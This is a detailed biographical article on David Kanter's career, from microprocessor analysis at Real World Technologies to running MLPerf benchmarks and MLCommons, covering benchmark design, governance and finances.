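# David Kanter's career: from microprocessor analyst to executive director of MLCommons and head of MLPerf

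## Chip analyst at Real World Technologies and consultant, to 2018

David Kanter (born 1982) is an American computer chip analyst who helped build MLPerf, a family of tests begun in 2018 that measure how fast and efficiently computer systems train and run AI models. He is also a founder of MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that has run MLPerf since 2020. He was its executive director from its launch until 26 June 2024, when Rebecca Weiss became interim executive director and Kanter became head of MLPerf, reporting to the board. Many online biographies still give his old title, including the OECD's page, *David Kanter*. The speaker biography for an April 2025 event, AI User Conference's *David Kanter*, gives the new one.

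Before his work on MLPerf and MLCommons, Kanter spent more than a decade studying how processors work and writing about them, mostly on the website Real World Technologies, or Real World Tech. Chip makers publish only part of how their products work. A microprocessor analyst combines that information with his own measurements and tries to explain the design and predict its performance for readers who buy chips, design them or invest in the companies.

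Most of this concerns the microarchitecture, the internal design by which a processor carries out its instructions. Two chips can run the same programs with completely different microarchitectures. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Bulldozer Review*, the speed of a single core (one of the several complete processing units on a modern chip) is determined by how many instructions it executes per clock cycle and how many cycles it completes per second. A core that averages 1.4 instructions per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second executes 4.2 billion instructions a second. Microarchitecture largely determines the number of instructions per cycle and limits the number of cycles per second.

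Kanter made his name by explaining why some systems are faster than others. A benchmark, which is a fixed task run under fixed rules on different systems, shows buyers which system is faster at that task but not the reason.

### Education, jobs and clients

Kanter grew up in Seattle, where he helped with the computers at his father's medical clinic and read hardware-review websites through middle and high school, according to Nutanix's *Shaping the Future of Enterprise AI with Intellectual Curiosity* (2025). At the University of Chicago he earned degrees with honors in economics and in mathematics with a specialization in computer science. He began writing for Real World Tech as a student and ended up running it when he moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

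His other early jobs are less clearly documented. The OECD page lists him as an early employee of Aster Data Systems, a database company, and as founder of a startup that worked on microprocessors and compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a processor can execute). The page gives neither a name nor a date for the startup. He consulted through a firm called Real World Insights. The 2025 conference biography describes him as its president for over two decades, but Kanter gave his previous job as principal analyst at the firm when he answered questions for TheBridge, a directory of people in technology and policy. He also said he had worked from home since 2007.

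His clients included Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm and HP, as well as KLA and Applied Materials, which make equipment for chip factories. He advised on intellectual property and performance analysis. Intel and Nvidia, which he also wrote about publicly, both paid him at some point. These biographies do not date the contracts, so readers cannot tell from them whether either company was a client when he wrote a particular article. Readers can still check the articles against information that came out later.

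### PhysX, July 2010

PhysX is a software library that game developers use to simulate moving objects such as debris, cloth and fluids. Nvidia acquired it in 2008 by buying Ageia, and adapted it to run on its own graphics processors (GPUs). On a PC without an Nvidia GPU, the physics ran more slowly on the central processor (CPU). According to *NVIDIA's PhysX being hobbled on CPUs?* (Mason, 2010), Nvidia advertised a speedup of two to four times from using the GPU. Kanter wanted to know what the CPU was doing when it ran PhysX.

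The answer depended on two families of instructions for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. The older family, x87, began with a separate maths chip from around 1980. It keeps numbers in a stack of eight registers (storage slots inside the processor) and works on one number, or one pair, at a time. The newer family, SSE, had been in Intel's chips for about a decade by 2010. Its registers are 128 bits wide, so one "packed" instruction can do the same operation on four 32-bit numbers at once.

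A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs in order. A program has to divide its work among several threads to keep several cores busy at the same time.

Kanter used VTune, an Intel profiling tool that reads event counts from the processor while programs run. He ran a game called Cryostasis and a demonstration program called Soft Bodies. First he found the process that took up the most time, then the busiest threads inside that process, then the modules (the separate library files) inside those threads. The results he published on Real World Tech come out like this:

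| Measurement | Cryostasis | Soft Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| x87 share of all instructions the program completed | about 31% | 31% |
| Share of the work in the busiest thread | 80% | 73% |
| x87 share of instructions inside the PhysX library | about 35% | 40% |
| Share of the program's x87 instructions that came from the PhysX library | 91% | 95% |
| Instructions per cycle inside the PhysX library | 1.4 | 1.4 |

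In Cryostasis, x87 operations outnumbered SSE arithmetic by roughly 100 to 1, and the PhysX library itself used no SSE arithmetic. The 1.4 in the last row is a healthy figure. The processor was working steadily rather than waiting for data, but each instruction accomplished little. Kanter's summary was that one thread did 80 to 90% of the work, which overstates his own figure of 73% for the demo. But the demo's second thread spent most of its time in a Windows library, so the physics did run in a single thread.

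In theory, Nvidia could have quadrupled performance by using packed SSE. Kanter thought about double was realistic on the CPUs of the day, enough to lift some games from under 24 frames a second to over 30. In *PhysX87*, the forum user jaafaman (2010) quotes this passage from the final page of Kanter's article.

Kanter could find no technical reason for the old instructions and concluded that "PhysX uses x87 because Ageia and now Nvidia want it that way." He argued that a slow CPU version made the GPU look better. He also wrote that Nvidia had no obligation to optimize for its competitors' products, but the coverage tended to overlook this qualification. SemiAccurate's *Nvidia purposefully hobbles PhysX on the CPU* (2010) treated deliberate sabotage as established.

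Mike Skolones, Nvidia's product manager for PhysX, told Ars Technica that it was "a creaky old codebase" but that it was unfair to accuse Nvidia of "intentionally hobbling the CPU" (*Nvidia PhysX Software is Ancient, Slow for CPUs*, 2010). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Sheds Light On Lack Of PhysX CPU Optimizations* gives the company's longer explanation. NovodeX began the code in 2002 or 2003, when many gamers' processors lacked SSE or its successor SSE2 and multi-core PCs had not yet arrived. Ageia bought NovodeX in 2004 and kept the engine. Nvidia then focused on the GPU version, and admitted to spending far more time tuning PhysX for the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 than for PCs. It said it could only do so much to an eight-year-old engine without breaking compatibility, and was already writing a replacement. An Nvidia spokesman promised that this next version would turn SSE on by default and spread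 work across cores automatically, as Geeks3D's *CPU PhysX* reported.

Geeks3D also objected that recompiling the library for SSE might change how a simulation comes out, because x87 holds intermediate results at 80 bits of precision. Kanter addressed this in the original article, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *PhysX uses x87 code*. He wrote that x87 cuts numbers down to 64 bits whenever they move from the registers to memory, so its results can already vary depending on when that happens. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but a developer with a finished game would still have had to retest it.

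Tom's Hardware's *PhysX On Systems With AMD Graphics Cards* repeated Kanter's profiling with another game, Mafia II, and got the same result. But when the testers recompiled a different physics engine, Bullet, from x87 to SSE2, it ran only 10 to 20% faster. Kanter's estimate that the speed could double may still hold, because it assumed packed instructions, and a plain recompile may leave most of the arithmetic working on one number at a time. The Bullet test suggests, though, that the larger gain would have taken more than the "day or two" of work that Mason quoted from the article.

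Geeks3D's tests, which ran PhysX on all the cores of a quad-core CPU, point to a second limit. With 120,000 particles, a high-end Nvidia GPU ran 29 simulation steps a second and the CPU ran 3, so doubling the CPU's speed would not have closed the gap. With 5,000 particles, the GPU ran 307 steps a second and the CPU ran 214, so the same doubling would have put the CPU ahead.

Kanter's instruction counts established that the x87 code was in Nvidia's library, not in the game. They were less decisive about threads, since Nvidia maintained that developers could already spread PhysX over several threads, and HotHardware left open whether Nvidia or the developers were to blame. Kanter inferred Nvidia's motive by ruling out technical explanations, but he underrated inertia. The counts would be the same whether Nvidia wanted its CPU code to be slow or had not bothered to speed it up.

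Nvidia's later release of PhysX 3.0 is better evidence. This rewritten version came out in May 2011, ten months after the article, and had more efficient multithreading. One of the original PhysX programmers later wrote that no one had crippled the old version. He said it was simply old, and that each major version had been faster than the one before. He was defending his own work, but the release history supports him. Neglect that happened to help Nvidia's GPU sales fits all of this better than sabotage does.

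### Sandy Bridge and Bulldozer, 2010

Kanter wrote his article on Sandy Bridge, Intel's next processor design, without a chip to measure. The article was out by 1 October 2010, when *Intel Sandy Bridge Architecture* (Closson, 2010) recommended it to readers. AMD's rival design, Bulldozer, would not reach reviewers for another year, so Kanter had only what the two companies had disclosed.

In *Intel's Sandy Bridge Microarchitecture*, published by Real World Tech, Kanter described a processor that resembled its predecessors externally but was largely new inside. Intel's chips had long executed instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs were ready, but Sandy Bridge used a new mechanism to track them. It also stored decoded instructions to avoid decoding them again. AMD's Bulldozer had a different design, in which each "module" contained two cores for whole-number arithmetic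 that shared one unit for fetching and decoding instructions and another for floating-point work.

Kanter compared one Sandy Bridge core with one Bulldozer module because each can run two threads. A lone thread gets the whole core on Sandy Bridge but only one of the module's two integer cores on Bulldozer, so he predicted that Sandy Bridge would be substantially faster on software with one or few threads. He expected Bulldozer to do well on heavily threaded software, especially integer work with many memory accesses, because a module had twice as many pipelines to memory as a Sandy Bridge core. He noted that neither company had disclosed clock speeds, though he expected Bulldozer's to be higher.

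The first half of Kanter's forecast held up. In *The Bulldozer Review*, Shimpi (2011) tested AMD's FX-8150 against Intel's Core i5-2500K and found Intel 44% faster in one single-threaded rendering test and nearly 50% faster in another, despite AMD's higher clock speed. This was arguably a safe forecast, since AMD had openly chosen to give up some speed per core. Kanter also did not foresee that the FX-8150 would be slower on a single thread than AMD's previous chip.

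The second half was partly right. The fair comparison is with Intel's Core i7-2600K, which ran eight threads, as the FX-8150 did. Bulldozer beat the 2600K at file compression and roughly tied with it in the heavily threaded stage of video encoding, but lost to it at encryption and in a financial simulation. When Shimpi compiled a large program, which uses many threads, Bulldozer was again slower than its predecessor.

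Kanter also made a smaller prediction, which took longer to test, that Intel's version of the "fused multiply-add" instruction would supplant AMD's. The instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, an operation common in numerical software. AMD's version, FMA4, uses four registers, three for the inputs and one for the result. Intel's version, FMA3, uses three and overwrites one of the inputs with the result. Kanter thought AMD's version was more elegant but expected it to end up as "a historical footnote".

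AMD supported both forms in Bulldozer's successor, Piledriver. In a Linux patch for its later Zen processors, it listed FMA4 among the instructions it was dropping, as KitGuru reported in *AMD cuts Bulldozer instructions from Zen processors*. According to btarunr, in *AMD "Zen" Does Support FMA4, Just Not Exposed*, testers found that Zen chips could still execute FMA4 instructions, although the chips did not list the feature as supported.

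### Tile-based rasterization, August 2016

In 2016, GPU specialists still did not fully understand how Nvidia's Maxwell chips did far more work per watt than the previous Kepler generation without a new manufacturing process. Nvidia had explained only part of the improvement, and some people suspected that it had borrowed a technique from phones.

A GPU builds a picture out of triangles, and rasterization is the step that works out which pixels each triangle covers. Desktop GPUs traditionally processed the triangles one at a time in the order the program submitted them, a method Samsung's developer guide calls immediate-mode rendering. Most phone GPUs instead divide the screen into tiles and draw every triangle that touches one tile before moving on to the next. A tile is small enough to stay in on-chip memory, so the GPU uses external memory less often, which saves time and power.

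Immediate-mode GPUs and GPUs that draw in tiles produce the same finished picture, so Kanter examined the picture half drawn. He used a small program written for DirectX, Microsoft's graphics interface, that drew overlapping triangles and stopped after a chosen number of pixels. On an immediate-mode GPU, the interrupted drawing shows the first triangles complete and the later ones missing. On Maxwell and its successor Pascal, parts of the screen had all their triangles while other parts were still blank. He could watch the tiles fill in by raising the pixel limit step by step.

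Smith (2016), in *Hidden Secrets*, called the evidence for tiling very convincing and thought tiling helped explain Nvidia's lead in efficiency over Intel and AMD. Tiling also made sense of Nvidia's disclosure that Maxwell had a 2,048-kilobyte on-chip cache, compared with 256 kilobytes in Kepler. PC Perspective's *Realworldtech with Compelling Evidence* (2016) connected the larger cache with the same effort to save memory bandwidth. The test did not measure how much power tiling saved, so how much it contributed to Maxwell's improvement remained a guess.

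This inference was much safer than the one about PhysX, because the order in which pixels appear follows directly from how the hardware draws, and a GPU that finishes each triangle in turn would not leave that pattern. In August 2013 Nvidia had also filed a patent application, with Hakura and Allison as inventors, on sorting graphics work into "cache tiles" and skipping the tiles that a given piece of work does not touch. A patent does not prove that a product uses the idea, but together with Kanter's pictures it leaves little doubt. By March 2017 TechPowerUp's *On NVIDIA's Tile-Based Rendering* (2017) could draw on Nvidia's developer blog as well as Kanter's video, and suggested that AMD's forthcoming design might be tackling the same problem.

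By then, Kanter was also writing for Microprocessor Report, a trade publication of the chip analysis firm the Linley Group. There he analyzed AMD's Zen, the design that replaced the Bulldozer family, and compared it with Intel's Skylake shortly before the first Zen chips went on sale in 2017. Coppock wrote in *CPU guru David Kanter digs into AMD's Zen and Ryzen technology* that Kanter's opinion was worth more than most on the internet.

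## The start of MLPerf, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 a company choosing computers for AI had to consider both training, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference, which is running the trained model to get answers. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of about 20 companies working on chips for training and more than 100 on chips for inference. Merritt (2018), in *AI Gets New Benchmark*, described a flood of new accelerators that the industry had no way to measure, and SiliconANGLE (2018) wrote that AI had historically lacked reliable, vendor-neutral benchmarks.

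Vendors instead published their own numbers, such as peak arithmetic speed, the number of operations a chip could perform each second if nothing held it up. Peak speed is a poor guide to real work. Reddi and colleagues later looked at ten systems running two object-detection models. One model needed 175 times as many operations per image as the other, but the systems ran it only 50 to 60 times more slowly.

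Vendors also chose their own tests. In May 2018 Intel reported that its Xeon processor was four times faster than Nvidia's V100 GPU on one translation model, using Intel's own maths library. But *Intel Wants You To Think Xeon When It Comes to Deep Learning* (Nagel, 2018) also quoted Intel calling the two chips comparable, at 22.5 and 23.2 sentences a second. A year later Intel announced a record of 7,878 images a second on ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition model, against the 7,844 on Nvidia's website, according to insideHPC's *Intel Xeon Scalable Processors Set Deep Learning Performance Record on ResNet-50* (2019). The lead was 0.4%, but the two companies had run their tests separately, and ResNet-50 existed in several subtly different versions.

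In a 2026 interview with theCUBE, Kanter compared the situation to buying a car when one seller quotes the acceleration, another mentions a turn signal and a third mentions airbags.

### Who started MLPerf

David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Google, presented MLPerf at an AI conference in New York on 2 May 2018. His co-presenters were Greg Diamos of Baidu, Cliff Young and Peter Mattson of Google, Peter Bailis of Stanford and Gu-Yeon Wei of Harvard. Patterson, Diamos and colleagues (2018), in *MLPerf*, wrote that the proposal came from four teams at two companies and two universities. Young (2018), in a work also titled *MLPerf*, named the four institutions as Baidu, Google, Harvard and Stanford. Mattson's conference biography credits him with originating the effort.

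The launch announcement, which MLCommons now hosts, listed AMD and Intel among the supporters but not Nvidia, which had joined by December.

Kanter was not among the presenters, and he is not on the contributor list in *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative*, slides from 4 June 2018 (Goyal, Narang and colleagues, 2018). That list covers only five institutions, so an independent consultant could have attended meetings without appearing on it. The best evidence is an August 2019 talk by MLPerf's general chair, who had no obvious reason to leave anyone out. In that talk, *ML Benchmark Design Challenges*, Mattson (2019) named six "founding leads": Bailis, Diamos, Patterson, Wei, Matei Zaharia of Stanford and himself. He listed Kanter among the seven inference chairs, affiliated with his consulting firm, Real World Insights.

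Later biographies are less consistent about Kanter's role. TheCUBE's page calls him the "founder and head of MLPerf". The AI User Conference biography, *David Kanter*, has "Founder and Head of MLPerf at MLCommons", and Nutanix uses a similar phrase with "co-founder". Either phrase could mean that he founded MLCommons and heads MLPerf. An old MLCommons leadership page is clearer. It describes Kanter as "a Founder" of MLCommons who "helps lead" MLPerf, and lists Mattson as a co-founder of both. AI Standards Hub's *Peter Mattson* calls Mattson the founder of both.

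Kanter's account from January 2021 fits the early documents. He said in Practical AI's *Accelerating ML innovation at MLCommons* that he was consulting when he "ended up falling in with" MLPerf, and that Mattson "really kind of dreamed it up". He also called Diamos one of the founders. By 2026 he was saying that "a group of us all came together", which is true of the first year or so but leaves unclear who was there at the start. Mattson and the other five leads founded MLPerf, and Kanter was an early participant who became one of its main organizers. He has a much stronger claim to being a founder of MLCommons.

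Kanter worked mostly on inference. The earliest dated document that names him is the June 2019 announcement of the inference benchmark on the MLCommons site. It lists him as one of four co-chairs of the working group, with Christine Cheng of Intel, Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard and Carole-Jean Wu of Facebook. The announcement mentions 11 months of work, so the group began around July 2018, though Kanter may have joined later. By November 2019 he was also co-chair for power measurement. He had led the mobile group too, according to a biography in his 2021 slides, *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*.

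The author lists also support this. Kanter is 21st of 37 authors on the 2019 paper about the training benchmark, in a long alphabetical run, and third on the inference paper. The first six names on the inference paper are also alphabetical after Reddi's, so his exact position means little, but being among those six suggests he had a large part in the work.

Several other chairs worked for companies that made AI chips or bought them in bulk. Kanter had no such employer, but he kept consulting during these years, and Intel and Nvidia were both clients of his at some point.

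### How the training test works

Each training benchmark starts with a public data set and a model. Mattson wanted models that were "cutting but not bleeding edge", and he preferred a usable data set now to a perfect one later. The June 2018 plan included speech recognition and sentiment analysis, but the first version included neither. Its seven benchmarks were image classification, two kinds of object detection, two translation models, recommendation, and the board game Go.

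The organizers then set a quality target. In the first round, the image-classification model had to label 74.9% of test images correctly. A system's score, called its time to train, is how long it takes to bring the model to that target.

Throughput, the number of examples a system processes each second, would be much cheaper to measure. But engineers can raise throughput in ways that slow down learning. Kanter's slides give two: less precise arithmetic and larger batches. A batch is the group of examples a system works through before it adjusts the model. Large batches keep the hardware busy, but the model gets fewer adjustments in each pass through the data and may need more passes. Here is an invented example, with 1.2 million training images:

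| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Time for one pass through the data | 600 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Passes needed to reach the quality target | 60 | 80 |
| Time to train | 10 hours | 10 hours 40 minutes |

System B processes 25% more images a second but finishes 40 minutes later. Without a quality target, its maker could advertise the higher throughput, or stop training early and advertise a short training time for a worse model.

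In Kanter's slides, the measured training time excludes system startup and data reformatting, because startup would count too heavily against large machines training on small benchmark data sets, and requiring one data format would favor some systems. These exclusions are reasonable for companies whose real training runs last weeks, but they also make the largest machines look faster.

Chance is a bigger problem, because training begins from random numbers and rounding errors can differ from run to run, so the same machine takes a different time on each attempt. Goyal and colleagues planned to take the median of five runs. The organizers later dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. Halving the scatter takes four times as many runs, and each one is expensive. For the image benchmarks, Mattson reported that the organizers settled for five runs, with 90% of runs on the same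 system falling within 5%. A lead of two or three percent is therefore weak evidence that one system is faster.

Companies and laboratories that run the benchmark can submit results in either of two divisions. The closed division requires the specified model, so that results are comparable. Submitters may rewrite the code, since no single program runs well on every chip, but the rewritten model must be mathematically equivalent to the original. The open division allows any model, so that submitters can show new ideas.

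Even in the closed division, submitters may adjust certain settings, such as the batch size. Finding good settings takes a lot of computing time, which gives rich companies an advantage. To reduce this advantage, MLPerf lets submitters copy settings from one another after the deadline and send in new results.

Submitters upload their code and run logs by the deadline, then review each other's entries and raise objections. MLPerf then publishes the results with the code and logs. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to catch a bad result. But they also share an interest in rules that suit established vendors, so it matters that people outside the group can check the published work too.

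Only Nvidia, Google and Intel entered the first round in December 2018. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf v0.5 Results Show DGX-2H Power* observed that all three had large software engineering teams, as one would expect of a test that lets submitters rewrite the code. According to the announcement on the MLCommons site, the organizers compared each submitted time with that of a single Nvidia P100 GPU running unoptimized code.

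HPCwire (2019) reported that the second round, on 10 July 2019, had 63 entries from five submitters. The organizers raised the image-classification target to 75.9% and suspended the recommendation benchmark until they had a larger data set. The open division received its first entry, though it used the standard model.

Mattson, Reddi and colleagues (2020) found in *MLPerf* that the best results on 16 chips were 1.3 times faster than in the first round, despite the higher targets. According to Mattson's slides, the rounds were six months apart and the hardware was unchanged, so most of the gain presumably came from software. The organizers credited the benchmark, though some of the software tuning would surely have happened without it. Looser rules on settings also helped, but HPCwire reported substantial gains even after allowing for rule changes.

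### How the inference test works

Kanter told The Next Platform in 2019 that his group had started with about ten inference benchmarks in mind and cut the list so it could release something good. The five that remained were a heavy and a light model each for image classification and object detection, and one model for translation.

An inference test starts with a trained model, which submitters may make faster at some loss of accuracy. The usual method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. The closed division allows this if the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. ResNet-50 starts at 76.46%, so a quantized version has to reach 75.70%. MobileNet, a small model for phones, lost too much accuracy when quantized, so the group lowered the model's requirement to 98% and supplied a ready-made 8-bit version.

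Submitters in the closed division may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Kanter's reason was that big companies skilled at retraining could otherwise lower precision to gain speed, then retrain to restore the accuracy. Reddi and colleagues conceded that the ban may be unrealistic for some deployments, but they put comparability first. Makers of unusual hardware, such as analog chips, could retrain in the open division.

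Every submitter uses the same program, the load generator, to send queries and time the answers. It can imitate four situations:

| Scenario | How queries arrive | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | Time within which 90% of answers arrive | Autocomplete while typing |
| Multiple stream | A group of inputs at fixed intervals, such as every 50 milliseconds | Largest group the system can keep up with | Driver assistance with several cameras |
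| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Queries per second within a time limit | Translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs processed per second | Sorting a photo collection |

The server scenario is hardest on hardware that needs large batches to run efficiently, because a website cannot keep a user waiting while a batch fills. For ResNet-50, at least 99% of answers had to arrive within 15 milliseconds.

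Checking a limit like that takes many queries. The group calculated the number, *n*, with the formula for the sample size of an opinion poll, *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*². *p* is the share of answers that must arrive on time (0.99), and *m* is the margin of error, which the group set at one twentieth of 1 − *p* (0.0005). For 99% confidence, *z* is about 2.576, so *n* is 262,742. The group rounded this up to 270,336, a multiple of 8,192.

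Peer review was harder for inference than for training because much inference software is proprietary. The group therefore wrote tests that don't require access to a system's code. One checks for caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when the same query returns. The test runs once with all queries different and once with repeats, and a system that is much faster with repeats is probably caching. Another test changes the random sequence of queries to detect software tuned to the official sequence.

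MLPerf released its first inference results on 6 November 2019. The 595 results came from 14 organizations, with 166 in the closed division and 429 in the open division, according to MLCommons (2019). The fastest system was about 10,000 times faster than the slowest. Reviewers had found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed results, including missed accuracy targets and misread rules. Experienced engineers had prepared these results for publication under their companies' names, so ordinary marketing claims were unlikely to have a lower error rate.

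The results also justified having several scenarios. Reddi and colleagues compared 11 systems and found that all of them were slower in the server scenario than offline, by 3% to 35% on ResNet-50 and by 39% to 55% on translation. A buyer choosing a system to run a website could not have worked out this loss from a record for images per second.

Submitters preferred the easier scenarios, though. Single stream and offline accounted for 118 of the 166 closed results, and multiple stream for only 15. By 2021, Kanter's slides showed that multiple stream was being phased out.

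MLPerf gave no overall inference score. The June 2018 plan had included an overall score for training, but the organizers dropped it because many companies enter only some of the benchmarks and buyers care about different ones. The decision was probably right, but it let each vendor advertise whichever results suited it.

When the results came out, Kanter promised benchmarks for speech recognition and recommendation, as well as a measure of power consumption. MLPerf had added all three by 2021. He was also the second author of *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (Reddi et al., 2020), which describes an app that runs similar tests on phones.

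Nvidia's 2020 developer conference still listed Kanter as "Independent" for his talk *MLPerf* (2020). By 8 July, Kisaco Research's *MLPerf, MLCommons, and improving benchmarking* (2020) listed him as MLPerf's executive director, five months before MLCommons formally launched.

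## Executive director of MLCommons, 2020 to June 2024

MLPerf began as an informal project run by consensus and handshake agreement, Kanter told Practical AI in January 2021, but its participants had agreed that this would only work for so long. By the time MLCommons launched, some 70 or 80 companies had sent representatives, and competitors were quoting the results in their advertising. The participants wanted an industry body to take over the tests, one that was, in Kanter's words, "owned by none, beholden to all".

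They set up MLCommons during 2020 and launched it on 3 December. They wanted to do more than measure speed. In Google's post *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), Mattson and two colleagues promised benchmarks, public data sets and "best practices". The main example of these practices was MLCube, a standard way of packaging an AI model so that it runs on different organizations' computers.

Kanter said the founders had asked whether the world needed another organization. They decided it did, because engineering bodies such as the Linux Foundation did not focus on AI, and AI bodies such as the Partnership on AI did not build things together. He was content to leave policy to others.

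### Members, money and decisions

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, in early 2025 a company with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 a year, plus another $90,000 to join, and one with 10 to 499 employees paid a fifth of those amounts. Academics joined free and could vote, while nonprofits and government bodies had no vote even if they paid. Voting members elect the board. Their representatives can also run for it and chair working groups, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*.

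Even in 2024, the organization had no employees, only contractors, and its executive director was one of them. Its tax returns therefore show no salary for Kanter, but list payments for "ED services" to his consulting firm, Real World Insights. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* and Siviq's *Real World Insights LLC*, both based on the tax returns.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Paid to Kanter's firm |
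|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37 million | $0.60 million | $317,085 |
| 2021 | $2.32 million | $1.37 million | $410,880 |
| 2022 | $2.99 million | $1.69 million | $396,441 |
| 2023 | $4.14 million | $2.91 million | $551,146 |
| 2024 | $7.82 million | $8.17 million | $568,435 |

The firm received more than half of MLCommons' total spending in 2020 and about a fifth in 2023. These payments went to the company, so they may differ from Kanter's own income.

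Kanter was not one of the board's nine voting members. The directors, including the board's president, Mattson, served part-time and unpaid. The 2024 return, which Siviq reproduces, lists average weekly hours of 3.5 for Mattson, between 1 and 2.5 for the other directors, and 32 for Kanter. Most of the daily running of MLCommons must therefore have fallen to Kanter, although he said in 2021 that he talked to Mattson almost every day.

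Other people made the larger choices. Kanter described the choice of the next data set as "sort of a board decision" that drew on members' wishes and researchers' advice. The working groups choose the speed tests. Under MLPerf's rules, a group starts about seven months before a round by deciding how many tests it can handle. It then picks subject areas, usually adding at most one, and a task force drafts each new test. An advisory board must approve the draft before the group votes on it or accepts it by consensus. The executive director has no part in this process under the rules, but is responsible for drafting a neutral press release on each round's results.

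### Growth from 2020 to 2024

When MLCommons launched, MLPerf already covered systems from smartphones to supercomputers. In June 2021 MLCommons added MLPerf Tiny, an inference test for sensors and other very low-power embedded devices. By November 2022 a round of Tiny had 59 speed results from eight organizations, 39 with energy measurements, according to MLCommons' *Latest MLPerf Results Display Gains for All* (2022). The supercomputer version reports throughput as well as time to train. In *MLCommons Leadership Evolution*, Kanter (2024) described a portfolio that ranged from microwatt devices to "multi-megawatt supercomputers", with tests for PCs and cars on the way. MLCommons' membership grew from just over 50 at its founding to more than 125 by 2025.

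Kanter led the inference, mobile and power groups before or around the time he became director. His role in the later tests is less clear. He was their spokesman, and in the 2022 release he welcomed first-time companies, but volunteers in the working groups designed the tests.

He spoke in more detail about the People's Speech, a collection of transcribed recordings for training speech-recognition systems. In January 2021 it held about 87,000 hours of audio, or ten years of continuous sound. Kanter said this was 30 to 40 times the size of any publicly available dataset. He thought a working system needed about 10,000 hours, which meant that small companies and universities could not build one from public data. Two members with speech teams were trying out an early version, and some testers had found ten terabytes too much to handle.

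Kanter had a personal reason to care about the project, because his mother relied on speech technology after a stroke. He also thought an organization should build data sets because the skills involved are mostly unwritten and are lost when volunteers or graduate students leave. He wanted permanent leads, including himself, to write the methods down and make each new data set cheaper. He did not describe collecting or processing any of the audio himself.

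Two later projects dealt with the use of data rather than its collection. MedPerf tests medical AI models by "federated evaluation", which means sending the model to each hospital to run on the patient records there, so the records never leave. Croissant is a common format for describing data sets, which lets software load them without custom code for each one. Mattson wrote that by June 2024 several major data portals used Croissant and drug companies were discussing MedPerf. He credited both projects to the community and mentioned no work by Kanter on either. However, Kanter had named medicine as a priority in 2021, and as director he ran the organization that supported both projects.

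### Companies that judge their own tests

The companies that MLPerf measures also pay for it, write its tests and rule on one another's results. After the board appointments announced in June 2021, eight of MLCommons' nine directors came from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Graphcore, Intel, Myrtle.ai, Nvidia and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2021). The ninth, Reddi of Harvard, was the only academic. Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm had all been Kanter's consulting clients. *AILuminate* (2025), an MLCommons paper, describes the board as balancing academia, small companies and large ones, which would have overstated its balance in 2021.

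Kanter compared benchmark organizations to courts, which "must be above reproach, must be open and equal to all". Judges step aside when they have a stake in a case, but MLPerf's rules allow interested parties on the review committee and rely on a "balance of interests" instead. A company may vote on an objection to its own result because its competitors vote too. In their paper on the phone benchmark, Reddi and colleagues consider it an advantage that industry both drives and audits the tests.

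The committee consists of the working-group chairs, the executive director, the board's president and a representative of each submitter. It aims for "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per company, and two-thirds of them must agree to throw out a deceptive entry. A chair whose organization has not submitted results breaks any tie, or a random number generator does if no such chair is available. The executive director has no vote, so Kanter could argue for or against Intel or Nvidia in a dispute but could not decide it.

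Other rules make cheating harder:

- Each submitter has to review at least one other entry.
- A company that enters a product as "available" must already have shipped it to an outside customer, or rented it to one if it is a cloud service.
- A company that enters a forthcoming product has to come back with the finished version, normally in the next round, and match its earlier score. Otherwise MLPerf marks the first result invalid.
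- After publication any member can challenge a result. At least four chairs screen the challenge, and if they take it up they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

MLPerf can also audit inference results. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* tells auditors to connect to the submitter's machine, rerun the tests and check that the scores come within about 2% of the originals. To catch a system that stores answers, the auditor can have the submitter remove a layer from the model. A system that actually runs the altered model will give bad answers at about the same speed, so one that still gives good answers cannot be running it.

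These checks do little about choices that suit all the submitters. The advisory boards are meant to bring in outside opinion, but some groups, such as the supercomputing one, may operate without them. The committee's deliberations are confidential, and customers have no vote on disputed results unless they submit results themselves. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, only members and approved test partners can have a result reviewed; anyone else who publishes a score must label it unverified.

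Published criticism of MLPerf has tended to focus on the companies that don't take part. The Next Platform reported that Nvidia and Qualcomm were the only chip makers to enter one round, and that the analyst Karl Freund had asked Nvidia where the others were. Nobody appears to have publicly accused Kanter of favoring a former client. MLCommons requires its officers and directors to disclose conflicts of interest every year and reminds them at each official meeting, but it does not publish what they disclose. Its tax returns show only what MLCommons itself paid, so they cannot establish whether Kanter kept any corporate clients while he was director. MLCommons also reported on its 2024 return that it had no whistleblower policy and that no independent accountant had audited its accounts.

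### The AI safety effort

In January 2021 Kanter expected benchmarks, data sets and best practices to keep MLCommons busy for at least five years. In 2023 it took on a quite different task when it formed a working group to measure how often AI chat systems give dangerous or harmful answers. Mattson chaired it with Percy Liang of Stanford and Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. Rebecca Weiss, a data scientist who had spent more than ten years at Mozilla, joined its leadership around the end of that year.

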